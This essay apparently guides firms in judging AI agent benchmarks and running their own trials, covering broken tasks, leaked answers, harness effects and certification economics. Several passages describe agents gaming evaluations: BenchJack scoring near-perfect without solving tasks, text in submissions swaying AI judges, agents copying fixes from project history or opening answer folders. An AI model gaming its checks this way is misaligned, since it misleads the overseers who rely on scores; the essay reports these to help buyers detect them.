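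An Elo rating doesn't show whether the preferred work was any good. If every agent left out the same crucial liability, the one with the neatest report could still come first. GDPval's scores are easier to interpret because they compare the agent's work with a human's. According to Epoch AI, an expert ranks the two or declares a tie, without knowing which is which. But the agent's work may lose to an excellent human report and still be usable, or win despite an error that the expert missed.

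A principal who needs finished work should look at the share of tasks completed in full at the first attempt, which is the only one of these scores that resembles the p in the formula for the required success rate. They should also look at pass^k if the testers publish it. Partial credit is more useful to a principal whose staff will finish the job, as long as the staff can see what is missing. Elo ratings can help with drawing up a shortlist.

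### A worked match: a due-diligence file

Suppose an investment firm wants to buy a food manufacturer. Before signing, it needs a due-diligence memo that describes any problems at the manufacturer that could change the price or stop the deal. The seller has put 2,500 contracts, accounts and other documents in an online data room. The firm will accept the memo if it identifies every problem worth more than $250,000 and cites the right document for each.

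An acceptable memo is worth $100,000 to the firm. An outside team would charge $60,000 for one, and for simplicity we assume its work is always acceptable. An agent would cost $1,000 to run, and a flawed memo that nobody caught would cost the firm $1 million on average. The agent must therefore succeed about 95% of the time to be as good a choice as the outside team. If the firm pays $20,000 for a review that catches 80% of flawed memos, and a rejected memo is worth nothing, the required success rate falls to 87%.

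GDPx contains a very similar job. In its finance example, a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the facts in roughly 2,000 files. The domain and the amount of searching both match. According to Tamindir, Gemini 4 Carbon was the only model to score above zero in finance, and every model scored zero in law. A strict grader could partly explain a zero, but a zero is no evidence that an agent would reach a required rate of 87%.

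Another benchmark from the same professions gives a much higher score. *APEX–Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks created by investment-banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. On the 452 tasks in Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, Qwen4 Max leads with a pass@1 of 59.1%. The firm should give more weight to GDPx, because its example resembles the whole job, from searching the files to the deal itself. The choice of benchmark doesn't change the decision here, since 59.1% is also far below 87%.

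The closest match in form comes from Harvey. *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence* (Pereyra, 2026) describes artificial data rooms with planted problems. One has more than 3,500 documents and about 45 million tokens, far more than a model can consider at once. Some problems are in a single contract, such as a customer's right to cancel if the company changes hands. Others show up only as a missing document or when the agent reads several documents together. The agent writes a memo, and the grader compares it with a list of the planted problems. The announcement gives no scores, but it identifies a likely weakness in agents, which tend to search for keywords and read selectively when due diligence requires them to read everything.

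An agent can find a problem and still leave it out of its memo. On ShellBench, 51% of failures involved missing information, and in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected that information. The investment firm should check the memo against the agent's working notes, if the harness keeps them.

The firm also needs evidence that the agent's citations support its claims. The AI judges that apply AA-Briefcase's rubrics see the agent's report but not the source files it cites, so they can check that a citation is specific but not that the source supports the claim. Artificial Analysis' version of Harvey's general legal benchmark compares the work with its source documents and gives no credit to work that contains a material fabrication. For this job, a score on that benchmark is better evidence than a high AA-Briefcase rating.

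All of these tests leave out part of the job. As Pereyra explains, the first reading of a data room leads to follow-up requests, interviews with the target's key people and more negotiation. None of the tests includes a finance director who gives a vague answer about a lost customer, so none shows whether an agent would notice and ask again. A grader that works from a list of planted problems also cannot give proper credit for a real problem that nobody planted. How much a problem matters also depends on the buyer. Losing a million-dollar contract might end one deal and barely affect another, and the firm may never have written down which kind of deal this is.

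On this evidence, the firm shouldn't give an agent the whole memo. It could still consider a smaller job, such as listing every clause that lets a customer cancel after a sale, with page references. The firm would need to set a new required success rate for that job and choose matching benchmarks again. GDP.pdf would be much more relevant, because its tasks include finding a clause buried in nested exhibits. Unless lawyers plan to reread the contracts, the firm should still use the all-criteria score rather than partial credit. Lawyers checking the list can correct a wrong page number in seconds, but they can't tell from the list alone that a clause is missing. The best all-criteria score is 33.4%.

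## Checking whether a published score can be trusted

A benchmark can closely resemble the firm's job and still produce a misleading score. Some of its tasks may be impossible, its grader may pass unfinished work, or the testers may have used a different agent from the one on sale. A buyer can check for most of these problems by reading the benchmark's documentation and looking for outside audits.

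In the migration example, suppose the high score the vendor advertised was on SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most widely quoted measures of programming agents.

### Broken tasks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent gets a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code as it stood before a human fixed it, and must write its own fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by asking three experts to review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and removing those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

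Some faulty problems remain in SWE-bench Verified. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 problems that none of five leading agents had solved, judged 14 of them invalid, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole set was faulty. A larger audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) suggests that this estimate was too low. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found that 59.4% of these problems had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

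That percentage doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI chose to check ones that models often failed. But it amounts to 82 faulty problems, which is at least 16% of the benchmark. An agent that failed those 82 and solved all the others would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so a better agent had little room to show that it was better.

The most common fault was tests that accepted only one particular solution. For example, one problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. Other tests check for work that the description leaves out. For one problem in a mathematics library, the human-written fix dealt with three bugs and the tests check all three, but the description given to the agent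 mentions only one.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with AI investigators judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a blog post about a separate audit of the full set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible because OpenAI also counts tasks whose tests are so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass.

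The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the new score is suspiciously high given these faults. The engineers considered lenient tests the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. About another 25% had other faults, most of which would make a task harder to pass. If those tasks were all impossible, no agent could score above about 75%, so agents must be passing some of them, either by guessing what the hidden tests require or by already having that information.

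Faulty tasks can also make good agents look inadequate. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and uses booking tools to handle the request. According to *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, and the best agent has an accuracy of 58.8%. A companion page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives results for the other 26 tasks, where the best accuracy is 83.1%. An airline that required a 70% success rate would shortlist five agents based on the clean results but none based on the original ones.

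The faults in those 24 tasks include wrong answer keys, answers that break the airline's policy, and flights on dates that have already passed. *SABER* (2025) found similar problems in τ-bench's shopping tasks, such as a customer who wants to pay "with the credit card" when several cards are on file. It introduced τ-Bench Verified, a corrected version of both the airline and shopping tasks. A buyer should look for a corrected version before relying on an older score.

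Most benchmarks have not been audited by a team of engineers, so some researchers have tried to automate the work. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI auditor inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks, including 14.1% of programming tasks, 20.6% of tasks that involve acting as an agent or using tools, and 38.4% of professional tasks. Leaving out the flagged tasks changed the ranking of models and raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by almost 10%.

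The auditor itself makes mistakes. The researchers compared an earlier version's findings with known faults in three benchmarks, and only 41% to 58% clearly matched one. Some of the rest were real faults that nobody had listed, but the true share of faulty tasks could still be well below 25.7%. The audit is most useful for finding suspicious tasks that a person can then read.

### Leaked answers

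Contamination means a model has seen a test's problems or answers during training. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because model developers train on public code, and that code includes the human fixes. Brand and Denain add that nearly half the problems in SWE-bench Verified come from a single project, Django, and that half of all the problems date from 2020 or earlier.

OpenAI checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in the set, with up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce specific details of some problems or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem's description and the human fix, including the exact line numbers, from the problem's identification number alone. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

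Contamination makes unfair tests easier to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version of Django. This knowledge would help the agent work on Django but wouldn't help the firm, whose old database has never been public.

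Answers can also leak during the test. Software projects keep a history of every change, which may include the human fix if the testers leave the later history in place. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from this history. *TAU-bench Airline* reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard removed a set of results in December 2025 because the harness included demonstrations taken from the test.

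Tasks written privately, or after the model's training data ended, are less likely to be contaminated. For example, experts wrote GDPval's tasks for the benchmark. If a benchmark has public and private tasks of similar difficulty, the firm can compare the agent's scores on the two sets. A much higher score on the public tasks would suggest that the agent has seen them.

### Graders that pass bad work

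*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a trustworthy result. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the attempt succeeded.

A simple way to check the first condition is to test an agent that does nothing. In some τ-bench tasks, a customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. An agent that returns empty replies also leaves the ticket unchanged, so it passes. This agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on GPT-4o. Before trusting a score, a buyer should find out what an agent with no relevant ability would get.

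Incomplete tests are a common reason graders pass bad work. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests covered too few inputs. Zhu and colleagues turned their conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in how they reported results. Even sound tests cover only part of what a principal needs, since a project's maintainers may reject code that passes them.

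An agent may also be able to interfere with the grader if the grader runs in the environment where the agent worked or relies on a report the agent could have altered. The reference answers may be stored where the agent can read them, and if the grader is an AI model, text in the submitted work may lead it to give a higher mark. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, an auditing program that looks for such weaknesses and tests whether they can be exploited. On nine of ten popular agent benchmarks, it got a near-perfect score without solving any tasks.

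BenchJack's results show that cheating was possible, but not that it produced any particular published score. But agents sometimes exploit graders without being told to, so a high score on an insecure benchmark needs a closer look. The weaknesses can often be repaired. On four benchmarks with sound basic designs, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. The buyer should therefore note which version of a benchmark a score comes from.

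Some newer benchmarks come with their makers' own answers to the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results, describes how a separate agent calculates each score on data that the tested agent can't reach, and how another agent reads the records of each run for signs of cheating. The paper also states that it has no human results for comparison. Benchmark makers may overlook their own mistakes, but specific claims like these are easy for someone else to check.

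If the vendor kept records of its benchmark runs, the firm could ask to see a few that the grader passed. An engineer who reads five may quickly notice that the agent never tested its own work, or that it found the answer in a file.

### Which agent took the test

Vendors often quote a score under the model's name alone, but the score measures the whole agent, including the harness that runs the model. Suppose a model scores 60% in a benchmark's standard harness and 85% in one its developer built. If the testers ran other models only in the standard harness, 60% is the fairer score to compare with theirs. A firm that plans to use the developer's harness might reasonably care more about the 85%.

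Real gaps can be almost this large, as these older SWE-bench Verified results collected by Brand and Denain show:

| Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 62.3%, without a custom harness | 70.2%, with a custom harness |
| GPT-4o | 23%, in SWE-Agent | 33.2%, in Agentless |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33%, in Epoch AI's own setup | 57.6%, in Agentless, as reported by DeepSeek |

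Some models did badly in Epoch AI's setup because they often failed to use its tools correctly, which ended the run. A developer may also have tuned its model for a particular harness. The firm should therefore ask whether its purchase will include the harness used to get the advertised score. If not, it should treat the score as an optimistic estimate.

The score also depends on the model's effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before acting. Higher effort costs more, but in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and report that it lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons. The firm can't assume that an agent tested at maximum effort would do worse at a cheaper setting, or that raising the effort would make a weak agent good enough.

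Budgets and repeated attempts can be harder to spot. Some harnesses generate several solutions and submit the one that looks best, so a result reported as a single attempt may have been chosen from five. This is legitimate if the firm will use the same harness and pay for the extra attempts. For the migration, the firm should record the model version, harness, tools, effort setting, time and spending limits, and number of attempts. If the vendor can't supply these details, the firm won't know whether it is buying the agent that was tested.

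Someone outside the company that published a score should also be able to reproduce it. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents its harness and hardware, and reports that the center reproduced OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4 in the same command-line agent. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported the score accurately. Reproducing the score doesn't correct for the benchmark's broken tasks, which affect both sets of results equally.

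### How items add up to a score

Most benchmarks report a simple average, which counts every item equally, but the firm may care about some tasks more than others. Suppose a database benchmark has 60 tasks on writing short queries, 30 on writing conversion scripts, and 10 on finding and repairing mismatched records. The firm cares most about repairing records, so it weights the three groups at 20%, 30% and 50%.

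| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Short queries (60 tasks) | 90% | 75% |
| Conversion scripts (30 tasks) | 70% | 75% |
| Mismatched records (10 tasks) | 30% | 70% |
| Simple average | 78% | 74.5% |
| Average with the firm's weights | 54% | 72.5% |

Agent X leads on the published average because most of the tasks are short queries, but Agent Y looks much better for the migration. The evidence for Agent Y's advantage is thin, because half of the firm's average depends on ten tasks, and the agents' results on those differ by only four tasks.

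A benchmark's weights also influence which abilities developers work on. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) models this as a principal-agent problem, with the benchmark's designer as the principal and an AI lab as the agent. The designer chooses how much each item counts, and the lab then decides how much effort to spend improving performance on each one. The designer wants the lab's effort to go where it does society the most good.

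The model is easiest to follow with one item. Let v be the item's weight in the benchmark score and w its value to society. Let x be its improvability, or how much the lab can raise its result for a given cost. The lab gains v for each point of improvement, and its costs rise faster and faster as it does more. At the lab's best level of effort, the result improves by vx and the effort costs ½v²x. The result also varies by chance, with variance s, and the lab dislikes this risk to a degree r, which adds a cost of ½rv²s. The designer therefore maximises

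wvx − ½v²x − ½rv²s.

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives the best weight:

v* = wx / (x + rs).

If an item's result contains no noise, its weight should equal its value to society. The noisier the item, the less it should count, because a lab that fears an unlucky result needs more reward to make the same effort. Suppose two items both have w, x and r equal to 1, but their variances are 0.25 and 3. The first should get a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.25, although society values them equally. An item that is hard to improve should also count for less, since a high weight would lead labs to put a lot of effort into it for little gain.

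With many items, the same kind of work can improve several at once. Haupt and colleagues put these connections into a matrix M and the noise into a matrix Σ, and the best weights become

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw,

where v* and w are now lists with one entry per item.

The researchers tried their approach on a set of question-answering tests. They estimated social value from a survey asking 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. By this measure, none of the mathematics tests was among the most valuable, though consumers or scientists might well have answered differently. The experiments used small models that answered in a single word or letter, so the results don't provide specific weights for long agent tasks.

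The firm can weight the tasks by how much they matter to its own job. Unlike the benchmark's designer, it can ignore how much performance on each task could improve, because its private weights won't affect what any lab does. It needs results for each task or group of tasks, but many leaderboards publish only the average.

### Who ran the test

A seller's accurate numbers can still mislead, because the seller may have chosen the tasks, the competitors and when to publish. DevRev (2026), a business software company, announced a benchmark called Enterprise-Bench that tests how well agents answer questions from scattered company data. On the largest dataset, DevRev's own product scored 94.3% and Anthropic's Claude Code scored 63.6%, although both used models from the same family.

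DevRev staff led the benchmark project, though the company calls it "vendor-neutral". The test focuses on fragmented data and access permissions, the problems DevRev's product is meant to solve, while Claude Code is best known as a programming tool. The professor who validated the benchmark sits on DevRev's board, as the announcement acknowledges. DevRev would presumably have been less likely to announce the results if its product had lost.

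None of this shows the result is wrong. An outside organisation, the Laude Institute, supplied the harness that ran the test, and DevRev has published the data, questions, grading criteria and records of the runs, so a competitor can rerun the test with its own agent properly set up. Until several competitors have done so, the 94.3% shows what DevRev's product can do on questions DevRev selected, and the 31-point lead is much weaker evidence of how well the alternatives perform.

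Independent testers have less reason to favour one agent but may also know less about how to get good results from it. DeepSeek's model scored nearly 25 points lower in Epoch AI's setup than in DeepSeek's own report. A seller's score is therefore often close to the best an agent can do, while an outsider's may be closer to what a new customer would get. If the two scores are similar, as they were for GPT-5.4, the firm can worry less about who ran the test. If they differ widely, it should ask what the seller did differently and whether its own staff could do the same.

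### When a certificate sorts good agents from poor ones

The firm might prefer to rely on a certificate from an organisation that has already tested the agent. For some certificates, a vendor's decision to apply can be informative even before anyone sees the results, because vendors of poor agents don't find it worthwhile to apply.

Suppose applying costs a vendor C, and a certificate brings in R in extra revenue. If a poor agent has probability α of passing, its vendor can expect to gain αR − C by applying. It stays away if this is negative, which means that

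α < C/R.

With C = $50,000 and R = $1,000,000, a poor agent's chance of passing must be below 5% to deter its vendor from seeking the certificate, while a good agent's must be above 5% to make seeking it worthwhile. As with Spence's signals, the certificate separates good agents from poor ones only if it is sufficiently harder for poor agents to get.

This follows from a more general rule in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022), which uses drug approval as an example. A company pays $10 million for a trial that leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company would gain $40 million on average. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs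 for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective, even though the trial is just as accurate.

As a certificate for AI agents became better known, it could fail in the same way. If its value to a vendor rose from $1 million to $5 million, the certifier would need to raise its fee or make the test strict enough that a poor agent's chance of passing was below 1% instead of below 5%.

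A small change to the pass mark can determine whether a weak agent's vendor applies for certification. Suppose the certifier gives each agent 50 tasks, and a weak agent has a 65% chance of success on each one, independently of the others. With a pass mark of 38 tasks, the weak agent passes 6.6% of the time, which is often enough for its vendor to apply. Raising the pass mark to 39 reduces this to 3.4%, and the vendor stays away. A strong agent with a 95% success rate passes almost every time with either pass mark.

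The cost of applying matters because benchmarks are often cheap to run. Kapoor and Stroebl spent about $40,000 on their 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. At that price, 50 tasks would cost $92. If that were the vendor's only cost and a certificate were worth $1 million, the vendor of a poor agent would stay away only if the agent's chance of passing were below 0.01%. Most published benchmarks therefore deter almost nobody, and their scores are only as informative as the tests themselves. A substantial fee would deter more vendors of poor agents, but it would also exclude a small vendor with a good agent and few customers. Bates and colleagues note that vendors who dislike risk may stay away even when their products are good.

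Retakes weaken the deterrent. Suppose $40,000 of the $50,000 goes on preparation, and each attempt costs $10,000. The vendor of the weak agent wouldn't pay for a single attempt with a 3.4% chance of success. But if the agent is allowed one retake after failing, its chance of passing rises to 6.7%, which is worth about $67,000 to the vendor. The expected cost is just under $60,000, so the vendor now applies. A certifier should therefore limit retakes, or charge enough for them to deter weak candidates, and it should disclose how many attempts each agent needed. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models both a candidate's decision to take part and its collection of evidence, and *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the framework to experiments that change as results come in.

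The rule also assumes that vendors know how good their agents are. Suppose each vendor in a group correctly believes that its agent has a 10% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak. With a pass mark of 39, each expects to gain about $131,000 from a $50,000 application, so they all apply. About 23% of the certified agents would be weak. Certification still raises the chance that an agent is strong from 10% to about 77%, but the test no longer deters vendors with weak agents from applying.

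A certification scheme can have more than one level. It deters poor candidates if their expected reward is no more than the cost of applying. Suppose a poor agent has an 18% chance of a basic certificate worth $100,000 and a 2% chance of an advanced one worth $1.5 million. Its expected reward is $18,000 + $30,000 = $48,000, so a $50,000 application fee is enough to deter it. Statisticians call the reward divided by the cost an e-value if its average for poor candidates is at most 1. A high e-value is strong evidence that a candidate is good, because poor candidates rarely get one.

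A certificate may cover an agent's conduct rather than its ability. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes one for agents that act inside a user's account on a digital platform, for example to compare products or make bookings. A platform could no longer refuse a certified agent simply because it was automated, but it could still exclude uncertified ones. To qualify, an agent would have to act only with the user's revocable permission, keep auditable records, respect limits on how often it uses the platform, and collect no more data than it needs.

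In Zhang and Xu's simulations, which they describe as illustrative, this arrangement does better than giving either the platform or the user full control. Such a certificate would give some evidence of an agent's disposition, but none of these requirements concerns competence. A certified agent could stay within its permissions throughout the migration and still attach thousands of orders to the wrong customers.

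## Running a trial on one's own tasks

In a trial, the firm gives an agent a sample of its own tasks and judges the results by its own standard. Published scores can narrow the choice to two or three agents, but only a trial shows how they handle the firm's own data and conventions. The trial's success rate is the firm's best estimate, before delegating, of p in the formula for the required success rate. Trials are expensive, though, so the firm often must decide from a few dozen results at most.

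### Setting up the trial

Finished work is the easiest source of tasks. Suppose the firm moved 100 tables when it replaced its accounting software two years ago. It knows how each job turned out, and mistakes that nobody noticed at the time, such as wrongly attached orders, have had two years to be discovered. The firm should draw the jobs at random, since staff may pick the ones they remember best. If a rare kind of table carries most of the risk, the firm can add extra tables of that kind and weight the results by how common each kind is in its actual work.

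The agent should start each job with a copy of the systems as they were before the work began, and it shouldn't be able to find the answer. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that the harness for GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, kept each task's correct answer in a folder that the agent could open, and that in many cases agents with web access went straight to a site that hosted the answers. In the firm's case, the finished tables may still be on a shared drive.

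The firm also needs to keep the jobs out of future models' training data, or it can't reuse them. A contract with the model provider can forbid training on them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that protects medical records this way.

The agent should get the same messy context that a new worker would get, including the original request, the old emails and the incomplete documentation. A tidy brief by someone who already knows the answer would make the job too easy. A new worker could also ask colleagues questions, such as what status code 7 used to mean, so a member of staff should be available to answer the agent's questions but not volunteer other information.

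The trial should use the model version, harness, tools and permissions that the firm plans to deploy, but on copies of the firm's systems so that the agent can't, for example, email real customers. Small faults in a harness can have large effects. Princeton's researchers found that their agents had failed every GAIA task with an Excel file because the harness lacked one software component. If the firm's staff fix a fault like this, or rewrite the instructions after seeing the agent fail, they need fresh jobs for the final test, because the new instructions may suit only the jobs that prompted them.

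The person who would normally accept the work should also judge the trial. *Research Update* (2025), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, covers agents' attempts at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The code often worked, but the maintainers couldn't easily have used it as it was because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. The agents were from early 2025, and newer ones may write tidier code.

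Reviewers also miss faults, so if an agent succeeds 70% of the time and the reviewer accepts a fifth of its failures, its apparent success rate is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 76%. Review in a trial should therefore be stricter than everyday review. The reviewer can compare the agent's versions of the old tables with the final corrected ones, which is rarely possible with new work.

Finally, the trial should include human work. The firm can mix its engineers' first submissions with the agent's work and remove the names, so that the reviewer judges both by the same standard. If the reviewer rejects two of 20 human tables, the engineers' estimated success rate is 90%. With the earlier prices and no later review, the agent's required success rate then falls from 82% to about 72%. Without this comparison, the firm might reject an agent for making mistakes that its own staff make just as often.

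### What practitioners do

Few teams run a trial like this. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use, and 15 of them evaluated their agents without a benchmark set. These teams relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare the results of giving different users different versions.

The other five teams built their own sets. One started from scratch with answers from experts, and four adapted existing material such as logs and support tickets. Several teams began with a small set of questions and answers they trusted, then added cases from real use that experts had reviewed. A firm with no suitable archive of finished jobs could start the same way.

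In the survey, only 39% of practitioners compared their agent with an alternative such as existing software or human work, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. An agent may replace a mix of people, old software and paperwork, which makes a direct comparison difficult.

Of the survey respondents who answered the question about evaluation methods, 74% used human judgement, the most common method, and 52% used an AI judge. All the interviewed teams that used AI judges also had people check some of the results. Descript, a video-editing company, moved from manual grading to AI graders but still has people check the graders periodically, according to Anthropic. In a trial of 20 jobs, a person can probably review everything. AI judges become more useful when the firm repeats the trial with each new version of the agent.

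The interviews suggest that teams skip formal test sets because they are hard to build. Some spent months collecting and labelling data, and one team could not tell whether its agent had handled an insurance request correctly until the financial losses or patient approvals came through. Pan and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own professional networks, and they caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

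Their results also don't show that a firm can safely skip a trial. The study covers only agents that reached at least a pilot, so it can't show how many other projects failed for lack of testing. In the survey, 68% of the agents also took at most ten steps before a person intervened, so someone could catch a mistake early. An agent that works on a database for days could do much more damage before anyone looked.

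### How many jobs to test

Suppose the agent does 18 of 20 jobs acceptably. Its observed success rate is 90%, but the standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. An agent with a true rate of 68% would do this well only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99% would do this badly about as rarely. The required 82% is inside the interval, so the trial hasn't shown that the agent meets it.

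The calculation is simpler when the agent never fails. An agent with success rate p gets n jobs right in a row with probability pⁿ. To claim a rate of at least p with 95% confidence, the firm needs enough successes to make that probability 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p).

For a rate of 82%, that means 16 straight successes. For 95% it means 59, and for 99% it means 299.

Reaching these numbers takes a lot of time when each job would take a person a full day. Suppose the agent also needs eight hours per job, and reviewing the result takes 27% as long as doing the job, as it did for the experts in GDPval.

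| Result | Claim it supports | Agent-hours | Review-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | Between 68% and 99% | 160 | 43 |
| 59 of 59 | At least 95% | 472 | 127 |
| 299 of 299 | At least 99% | 2,392 | 645 |

The agent could do all the jobs in parallel, so its part of the trial needn't take long. Review is the bottleneck, because few people at the firm can judge the work. For one reviewer, 645 hours is about four months of full-time work, and including an equal amount of human work would double that time.

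A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true success rate of 97% has only a 17% chance of getting 59 jobs right in a row. The firm can allow failures if it tests more jobs. It can allow one failure in 93 jobs for a 95% claim, and one in 25 or two in 33 for an 82% claim.

### What a good result implies

The firm may not need 95% confidence, since it only has to choose the better option. It can combine the trial results with its earlier beliefs to estimate the chance that the next job will succeed.

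Suppose the firm thinks the agent is equally likely to be good, with a 90% success rate, or poor, with a 60% rate. The average is 75%, so without a trial the firm would use its engineer. It decides to test 20 jobs and set the pass mark at 16. A good agent passes 95.7% of the time and a poor one 5.1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an agent which passes is good is

0.957 × 0.5 / (0.957 × 0.5 + 0.051 × 0.5) ≈ 95%.

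The chance that its next job succeeds is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 88.5%, comfortably above the required 82%.

But the firm will know the exact score as well as whether the agent passed, and the score matters a great deal near the pass mark:

| Successes in 20 jobs | Chance the agent is good | Chance the next job succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30% | 69% |
| 16 | 72% | 81.6% |
| 17 | 94% | 88% |
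| 18 | 99% | 90% |

An agent that scores exactly 16 falls just short of the required rate, which is 81.7% before rounding. The average for all passing agents looks much better because most good agents score above 16. The firm should therefore set the pass mark at 17 or use the exact score.

These results depend on what the firm believed beforehand. If it had thought the agent only 10% likely to be good, a pass at 16 or above would raise that to about 68%, and the chance of success on the next job would be 80%, which is still too low. The example also assumes that there are only two kinds of agent. If the firm had considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, 17 successes in 20 would make the next job (17 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 82% likely to succeed, which barely meets the requirement.

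Testing several agents makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If three poor agents each do 20 jobs, there is about a 15% chance that at least one of them scores 16 or more. Trying many versions of the instructions and keeping the best result creates the same problem, so the firm should test the winner on new jobs before relying on its score.

At the prices in the customer-table example, delegating one table without review gains the firm $650 if the agent is good and loses $250 if it is poor, while using the engineer gains $400. A 20-job trial with a pass mark of 17 raises the firm's expected payoff by about $103 a table; a perfect test would raise it by $125. If each trial job costs $50 to run and $100 to check, the trial costs $3,000 and pays for itself only if the firm has at least 30 similar tables to move.

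A smaller trial can be the better choice. A 10-job trial with a pass mark of nine would cost $1,500 and gain the firm about $77 a table. With 50 tables to move, the net gain would be about $2,300, slightly more than the $2,200 from the 20-job trial. With 100 tables, the 20-job trial would have the higher net gain. Neither trial would be worth running for a single table.

### Comparing agents on fewer tasks

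A firm that only wants to know which of several agents is best can sometimes leave out most of the tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested this on eight benchmarks, with results from 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. It proposes keeping only the tasks that agents passed in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. Tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to show which agent is better. In a standard statistical model of testing, the information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of passing. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%.

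The rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% on the seven benchmarks that suited it. At typical prices, a full run of one agent on the selected benchmarks from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $800, and the shorter version would save about $450. The rankings stayed close to those from the full results, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean an identical order) and a low of 0.87.

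Choosing only the hardest tasks worked much worse, with an average correlation of 0.64. If a firm tests agents only on its most difficult jobs and every agent fails, it won't learn which is best.

The shorter tests were less dependable for predicting an agent's actual score on the full benchmark, especially when the agent used a harness that wasn't in the earlier results. The best selection methods explained 90% of the variation in scores under the easiest conditions, but only 65% for unfamiliar harnesses. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the shorter tests to make absolute claims about capability.

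The firm needs to estimate the agent's success rate on its own work, p, so that it can compare p with the rate it requires. Suppose an agent succeeds on 98% of easy jobs, 50% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones, and the firm's work is 70% easy, 20% medium and 10% hard. The agent's overall success rate is about 80%, but a trial with only medium jobs would put it at 50%. The firm could use medium jobs to choose between agents, then test the winner on a fresh random sample of its work to estimate p.

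A team running its own trial may not have enough earlier results even for the method's first step. Ndzomga estimates that the method needs five to ten agents' results on the full set of tasks to be usable, and about 15 to be stable. SciCode, the eighth benchmark, had too few tasks of medium difficulty for the method to work.

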